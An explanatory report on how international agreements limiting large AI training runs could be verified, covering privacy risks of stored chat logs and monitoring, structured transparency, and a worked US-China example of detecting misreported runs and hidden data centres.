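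In May 2025 US judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers were suing the company for copyright infringement and the deleted chats might contain evidence. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the order covered free and most paying users, even if they deleted a chat or used the temporary mode, but not business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a few legal and security staff could open.

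OpenAI's duty to store new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It must still preserve older chats, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

### Data protection law

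The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows long storage of personal data under certain conditions. A company may collect the data only for a stated purpose, and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask the company to delete their data. A law that requires storage overrides such requests, but it must be an EU or national law, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A company's promise to a foreign regulator would therefore not be enough.

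In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The court objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime and did not require independent approval before officials saw the data. It has since allowed general storage of most such records only to counter a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review.

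An agreement to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI might meet the national security condition. But replay checks would store the conversations themselves, so judges would probably be at least as strict.

Baker and colleagues suggest five ways to reduce the problem, which an agreement could combine:

- exempt small users, and check the identities of a sample of them to confirm that they really are small;
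- let large customers keep their own records and produce them on request;
- delete records after a short time, perhaps days, if nothing looks wrong;
- encrypt the records and keep them in the customer's own country;
- keep only a random sample, which the Verifier picks from the hashes.

### Technical data that reveal text

Power readings and similar measurements are attractive partly because they contain no text. Gargiulo and Kulp call the telemetry that chips report "privacy-preserving". But a study Kulp co-wrote, *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026), gives reason for caution.

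Researchers recorded which parts, called experts, a mixture-of-experts model chose for each token. Their program used only these choices to recover 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. The choices contain up to 206 bits of information per token, and it takes fewer than 18 bits to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000.

An electricity meter that takes one reading a second is far too slow to reveal conversations, since a chip may produce 2,000 tokens in that time. Fast probes and taps on the cables between chips are a greater risk. Nuriyev and Kulp tested one model on short passages and started from a complete record of its choices, without trying to obtain that record from physical measurements. Earlier researchers, however, had inferred such choices from a chip's performance counters. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting records of the model's choices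 as carefully as the text itself, so an agreement can't treat every technical measurement as harmless.

### Customers who rent chips

Someone planning a forbidden training run could rent 10,000 chips through 20 accounts with 500 chips each, so that no single account looked unusual. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, would help a cloud provider notice that the accounts are linked.

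In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have recorded each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, along with the IP addresses and times of their logins. They would have kept these records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to report certain large training runs by foreign customers.

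Besides identifying a customer, these records include login addresses and times, which show roughly where its staff work and when. Combined with bills, they show when a start-up is preparing a new model, which would interest a competitor, particularly one that also owns the cloud service the start-up uses.

An agreement could limit the checks to customers who rent many chips. If checks began at 100 chips, a customer trying to avoid them would need more than 100 accounts to rent 10,000 chips, which would be awkward to arrange. If they began at 1,000, eleven accounts would be enough. A lower threshold would catch more cheats, but it would also require records on university groups and small companies.

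### Staff and researchers

Rules on AI research require the closest monitoring of people, because research leaves so little physical evidence. Besides interviews, Scher's catalogue includes:

- monitoring software on researchers' work devices, with outside inspectors overseeing it;
- secured offices where researchers may not use personal devices;
- interception of communications, and questions to people close to the researchers;
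- sting operations that offer researchers work on a fake secret project;
- searches of properties, files and computers.

Many employers already use monitoring software, but giving outside inspectors a role would be new. Scher suggests automated analysis to limit what the inspectors see. For searches, he wants international warrants, because a government might be lenient with its own researchers and foreign authorities might overreach. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant.

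Scher would also fund research into lie detection, which Baker and colleagues oppose. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. But suppose inspectors tested 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 were working on a secret project, and the test flagged 80 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 16 of the 20, along with about 2,000 researchers who had no part in the project.

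The number of people monitored depends on who counts as "high-risk". Scher gives a range from thousands, if the term covers only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, if it covers all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies.

Open research would suffer too. Scher's mechanisms include registering research plans in advance and submitting results for review before publication. The United States has precedents. Information on nuclear weapon design is secret there from the moment someone creates it, and the government can block the publication of a patent application. AI researchers, by contrast, often share their code publicly as they work.

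Scher expects a ban to cut work on leading-edge AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. The ban could also discourage permitted work. Scher concedes that it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead. A scientist working on cheaper medical models, for example, may not know in advance whether the results will be legal to publish, and some scientists in that position would probably choose another subject.

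### New uses for the same system

Data that a company keeps for one purpose can later be used for another. OpenAI stores tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to give 20 million de-identified logs to the newspapers and other plaintiffs suing it, and a district court upheld the order in January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she ordered the company to produce 88 million more in March 2026.

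Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a court order protecting the material. These protections help, but people often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in ways that identify them without a name. An archive for replay checks would attract similar requests from police, tax offices and litigants unless the law ruled them out.

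Monitoring tools can also be repurposed. One of Scher's mechanisms is a classifier that screens every user prompt and model response for forbidden research. He notes that many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding this one would be fairly easy. Adding a screen for political criticism would be no harder technically, and users might never find out.

Verification can concentrate power as well as information. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that would stop working without regular approval from the Verifier. Such chips would make a hidden data centre useless, but whoever gives approval could also shut down lawful work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can switch chips off. Another option is to let the Verifier see every approval but not refuse any.

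The alternative to monitoring may also be restrictive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States bars whole countries from buying its best chips, which affects harmless users along with military ones. If an exporter could check how buyers used the chips, it might not need such a broad ban.

### The dispute over scanning messages

Europeans have been arguing about a similar system since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". It could have required messaging services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Since the service can't read those messages, the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before encryption. In the simplest form of scanning, software computes a kind of hash for each picture and compares it with the hashes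 of known abuse images.

Supporters argue that encryption hides images of child sexual abuse from the only companies able to find them, and that every new copy harms the victims again. Comparing hashes also reveals nothing about other pictures, apart from rare false matches. Opponents object that the software searches everyone's phone without suspicion, and that outsiders can't check which images are on the list of hashes, so a government could add others. Searching for new images, or for adults grooming children, is more intrusive because it requires a classifier, whose mistakes could expose family photographs to strangers. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to scan photos on its devices and abandoned it the next year.

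In November 2025 the EU's governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objects that the text still rewards or penalises companies according to whether they scan "voluntarily". *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026) credits public pressure and the European Parliament with preventing a deal that September to make mass scanning permanently legal. Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, campaigns against the law.

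By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary law lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. The negotiators still disagreed about whether scanning may look for new images and grooming, and whether a judge must approve it and limit it to particular targets.

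Checks in large AI data centres would not install anything on people's phones, and chatbot companies can already read most of the conversations they handle. Comparing the hash of a model's weights with an approved list doesn't involve users' text. But screening every prompt for forbidden research would resemble the most disputed kind of message scanning, because a classifier would search everyone's text for content nobody had seen before.

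### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, argue that people often don't have to choose between using data and keeping it private. Under structured transparency, the parties decide in advance who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. They then enforce those rules by technical means as far as possible. Similarly, an airport sniffer dog can show that a bag is safe without anyone seeing what is inside.

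Ordinary disclosure is cruder for three reasons. Anyone who receives data can copy them and use them for another purpose. Disclosing one fact can also reveal others, as when a driver's licence shown to prove someone's age reveals their address. A trusted third party could look at the data and report only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to oversee that party. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that technical tools can help with this last problem by letting even small organisations audit information they can't see.

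Amodo, the firm behind the pilot with network taps, wants all AI verification to work this way. Trask and colleagues list five components, and each has a counterpart in a case where a regulator is allowed to learn only whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Component | What it ensures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees the data during processing | A neutral verification facility adds up the operations from confidential records |
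| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out the data from the result | Only "over" or "not over" leaves the facility |
| Input verification | The data are genuine | The records match hashes made during the run |
| Output verification | The calculation is correct | The facility replays a sample, or the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The regulator and the developer must both approve any new question |

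If the run took 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator learns only that it was not over the limit, and nothing about the data, the code or the customers. However, as with the information barriers described earlier, the regulator could work out the size of the run by asking repeatedly with different limits.

| Limit in the question | Answer | What the regulator now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | Not over | At most 8 × 10²⁵ |
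| 4 × 10²⁵ | Over | Between 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | Over | Between 6 and 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 × 10²⁵ | Not over | Between 6 and 7 × 10²⁵ |

Even when the limit is fixed, repeated checks can leak information. Suppose the regulator knows when another run began and asks every week whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. If the answer changes between day 70 and day 77, the regulator can infer that the developer is using about 38,000 to 41,000 H100 chips, at the speed assumed in earlier examples. Asking only once, after the run ends, would prevent this, but it would then be too late to stop a forbidden run.

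Answers to questions about users can also reveal private information. If a regulator learns that 12 people in an office of 50 asked a chatbot about a certain subject, and that the number fell to 11 after one of them left, it can infer that the person who left had asked about it. Adding a little random error to each count hides individuals, but doing the same to measurements of training runs would make a training limit harder to enforce, because runs close to the limit might be wrongly judged to be above or below it.

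Privacy protection is weakest when something looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest the Prover could then agree to let the tests release more information or let more people examine its records. They warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or a small amount of user data.

Structured transparency also doesn't settle who should learn what, which Trask and colleagues deliberately leave open. A system that gave a government the names of its critics and nothing else would meet their definition. The law has to determine which questions are acceptable.

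### Legal limits

The simplest way to protect privacy is to limit who is monitored. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of thousands of chips, which they think could rise to hundreds of thousands. That would exempt home computers and most university clusters. Such a threshold suits rules on large training runs but not a ban on research, since many new methods need only a few chips. Scher concedes that monitoring chips for forbidden experiments would have to be very widespread to work.

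A deletion date limits what anyone can do with old data. If the Verifier picked 3,200 records every evening from that day's hashes, the Prover could delete the rest overnight, and a year's archive would hold only about 1.2 million records. But a whistleblower may come forward months after a violation, when the Prover would already have deleted most of the evidence. Keeping everything for a month or two would be a compromise, though a court might still find it excessive.

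Independent oversight matters most when someone wants to open the stored conversations. The Prover could encrypt them so that opening them takes two of three keys, held separately by the Prover, the Verifier and a court. The Verifier then couldn't read anything alone, but could investigate with the court's agreement if the Prover refused. However, the Prover and the Verifier could still open the archive together without the court, and if both are governments, they may share an interest in what their citizens write. Requiring the court's key every time would prevent this but add some delay. The judges would also have to be independent of both governments, which is difficult if the host country can veto their appointment.

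## One agreement checked from start to finish

Daley gives an example agreement that shows how the methods could work together. The United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run on covered chips above a set amount of computation. A run of that size would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and the other side could monitor it. The agreement would give each government warning of the other's large training runs but would not limit the size of the models either country could train.

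National law in both countries would require AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive narrowly defined reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If it found signs of a violation, it would request managed access, a visit under restrictions that protect the host's other secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

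Daley does not specify the amount of computation. Suppose it is 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the California and New York laws, and that all chips are H100s running at the speed assumed in earlier examples. Suppose also that the secretariat has working versions of the tools described so far, although several are still at the research stage.

The agreement does not restrict models' capabilities, so the secretariat does not need to ask whether declared models and data meet the rule, which is one of the four questions for any check. Baker and colleagues add that a rule on training alone does not require a Verifier to check the details of other work, only to confirm how much computing went into training and how much into everything else.

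### An honest run

A developer plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. It declares the site, the chips, the dates and the expected computation, and hands over hashes of its code and starting weights.

Before the run starts, the secretariat compares the chips' serial numbers with the registry and measures signal delays to confirm roughly where the chips are. This could take less than a day. Inspectors then visit the site to count a random sample, which takes longer.

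During the run, a meter on the site's main supply should show about 2,400 megawatt-hours a day and the regular power pattern of training. The developer also hashes the weights it saves, so that the secretariat can pick segments to replay. For a run of this size, replaying 300 of 100,000 segments would take a neutral verification facility with 1,000 chips almost four weeks, so the facility would have to start before training ended.

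A run that follows the rules can still set off an alarm. Suppose the site uses 9,600 megawatt-hours more than the developer planned. The developer says a fault forced it to repeat four days of work, and the secretariat checks this against the repair log and the saved weights. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle such questions.

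### A misreported run at a known site

Suppose the operator of the same site declares only inference but secretly trains a model on a third of the chips. The training run passes 10²⁶ operations after about 87 days.

The power meter could give the earliest warning, usually within a day if it worked as well as in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. But the simulated training job used 90 percent of the power available for AI work, and a job using a third of that power would be harder to detect.

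The next step, replaying the declared inference, takes hours or days. If the operator invented a third of its inference records to account for the missing chip time, ten random challenges would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one false record.

If the operator invented no work to fill the gap, only compute accounting would reveal it, at the end of the reporting period. The declared work would add up to about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations at a site that the secretariat expected to do 3.1 × 10²⁶. The operator could reply that its chips ran at 27 percent of their peak speed instead of 40 percent. Some honest data centres are that inefficient, so the secretariat could not tell from the gap alone whether the operator had left work undeclared.

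Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, from mildest to most severe. The table applies them to this case.

| Response | What would happen at this site | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains the low speed and supplies records | Gives a cheat more time |
| Focused investigation | The secretariat replays many more records and interviews the staff responsible for the chips | Takes up inspectors and computers |
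| More intrusive checks | Tests report more than a yes or no, or more people may read the operator's records | Trade secrets may leak |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches off some or all of its chips | Costs about $4.8 million a day for the whole site, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour |
| Partial penalty | The other government imposes part of the agreed punishment | May punish an innocent operator |

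The secretariat would have to complete enough of these steps in less than 87 days to stop the run. If operators reported only every three months, the training could be over before anyone compared the figures. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises about in proportion to its frequency, so weekly reports would cost roughly 13 times as much as quarterly ones. They see limited value in gaining a few hours when clarifications and political discussions take days.

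The secretariat would also have to find out who was responsible. A cloud customer might have deceived the operator, or a company its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own computers or in their own territory. Since they should notice a violation before a foreign inspector does, failing to report it would suggest that they were involved.

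### A run at an undeclared site

For the last case, suppose a government hides 30,000 chips in an undeclared building. The site draws about 30 megawatts and reaches 10²⁶ operations in just over three months. The secretariat has no meter or network tap there and no records to replay.

The search has to start with the chip supply, ideally before training begins. An inventory could show that 30,000 chips are missing, months before anyone switches them on. It wouldn't show where they were, but investigators would know how many to look for. If the chips are all in one place, that place needs about 30 megawatts of power and cooling, so investigators could ignore most buildings in satellite images and electricity records. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might narrow the search further. The search could take months or years and might not find the chips.

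Suppose a satellite image shows a warehouse with enough cooling equipment for a data center, and the owner says it is a cryptocurrency mine. The secretariat would ask for documents and then for managed access. A visit should settle the matter faster than a visit to a known site would, because inspectors only have to check whether AI chips are there, not work out what the chips have been computing.

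The host might refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. If inspectors got in only after training had finished, the weights could already have been moved. The other government would have lost its advance warning, but it would know that a secret model probably existed.

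The hidden chips might also be in a third country. Daley limits the example to two states for simplicity and says a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips or cloud services.

### How the checks combine

Suppose three independent checks would detect a violation with chances of 60, 50 and 40 percent. These figures, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The chance that all three miss the violation is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one detects it is 88 percent.

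If there is a 20 percent chance that the run is at a site none of the checks covers, the overall chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70 percent. The table shows how much various improvements would help.

| Change | Detection at covered sites | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 70% |
| Improve the best check from 60% to 80% | 94% | 75% |
| Add a fourth check with a 50% chance at the same sites | 94% | 75% |
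| Halve the chance of an uncovered site to 10% | 88% | 79% |

Finding more sites helps most in this example. A whistleblower programme with even a 30 percent chance of exposing a run at an uncovered site would raise the original total to 76 percent.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the checks fail independently, but one corrupt technician might disable two of them. If the 50 percent check caught only violations that the 60 percent check also caught, the total would fall from 70 to 61 percent. The calculation also assumes that the site is chosen at random, but a cheat would choose one that the checks miss.

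Using three checks also raises the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs, at least one of the three will flag about 6 percent of them. If the secretariat acted only when at least two checks flagged the same run, false alarms would fall to about 0.1 percent, but detection at covered sites would fall from 88 to 50 percent. A sensible compromise would be to ask questions after one alarm and demand a visit after two.

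### How feasible specialists think it is

In 2025 Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, rated whether governments could verify several kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
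| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Daley's agreement belongs in the fourth row. The "yes" there is an expert judgement, but it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computation needed, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They also make the rating conditional on political will, without which they expect computations to stay largely unverifiable.

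Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress. Several of their unsolved problems bear directly on Daley's agreement:

- estimating how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, which would help to settle the dispute over the misreported run;
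- using the traffic between chips to confirm that a cluster did only the declared work;
- designing and making suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof server cases, perhaps millions of them;
- building small computing clusters that both sides can secure.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could each in principle verify an agreement alone. Harack and colleagues think such methods are quick to set up but too unreliable to verify an agreement by themselves. Their caution seems justified so far, because nobody has measured how often these methods expose a secret AI project.

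The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The open model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit.

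Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods. The draft restricts research on more capable AI and research that could undermine verification. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Enforcement could go beyond sanctions and include disrupting a forbidden project.

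MIRI's limit is a hundredth of the one in the example, which makes hidden sites far more dangerous. The secret site with 30,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a day. A site with 300 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, could do it in about three months. The draft's rule on groups of 16 chips addresses this, since 16 H100s would need about five years, but the rule makes the inventory much harder to complete.

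The draft argued in 2025 that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. It acknowledges that the political will is missing, that inspections might leak secrets, that governments could abuse the controls, and that a secret state project might succeed anyway. It therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Advance declarations like Daley's could be one of these.

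In November 2026 Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the example, inspections seem to fit the first label, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and chip registries and network taps the third. The researchers say some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

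The study adds to the evidence that specialists in China take the subject seriously. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong also calls for tamper-evident records that are not held by the developer alone. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some computations, but proving an entire large training run is still impractical.

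### Why sceptics doubt it would work

Some sceptics doubt that either country would want such an agreement. Daley concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Money is another obstacle. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and companies and officials in the United States fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. An agreement that only requires declarations is easier to accept than a slowdown, but a government may still prefer to keep its largest project secret.

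Others expect the agreement to fail after both sides sign it. A commenter on the online version of Cankaya's system overview predicts that AI inspectors looking for forbidden uses would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could then persuade the Verifier to ignore them. The commenter says a fixed limit on computation leaves less to interpretation than such inspectors do. Daley's agreement has a fixed limit, but the dispute over the misreported run shows that measurements can be ambiguous too.

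The undeclared site is a more serious problem, because better meters and replays would not help to find it and the search depends on inventories that nobody has completed. The best answer is a high limit. A secret run above 10²⁶ needs either a large site or a long time, and both give investigators more chances to find it. But if the limit stays high, more dangerous models will go undeclared as algorithms improve.

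Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact between the two governments could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. A sceptic could agree and still point out that today's tools do not provide that confidence.

### Demand and preparation in 2026

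On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress at the frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask any company to slow down now. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

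Politicians responded quickly, but mostly with statements. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. On 4 August, US Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments. The public is receptive too. In an October Associated Press–NORC poll, cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

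The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. The dialogue dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips and military AI makes the dialogue vulnerable to disputes about access and verification.

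Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on FlexHEG devices. They also count $2 million to $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification. This early funding was small compared with the cost of renting the chips for the honest run in the example, which would be about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots, then having world-class experts attack the verification equipment before it is manufactured in quantity. Lucid Computing's test site covers the first two steps on a small scale over 18 months. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the site as two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The equipment has to verify claims about where the chips are, how the operator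 uses them and which model they have loaded.

Lucid does not see the attacking team's test plan in advance. It wants the equipment to detect when someone moves the chips without permission or sends more network traffic than the rules allow, and it aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. If that accuracy held at the site in the example, the error would be about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, which is less than a third of the example's limit but about 30 times MIRI's limit.

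Lucid Computing does not consider the system good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to extend it from 16 chips to 100,000, and it can't detect anything at an undeclared site.
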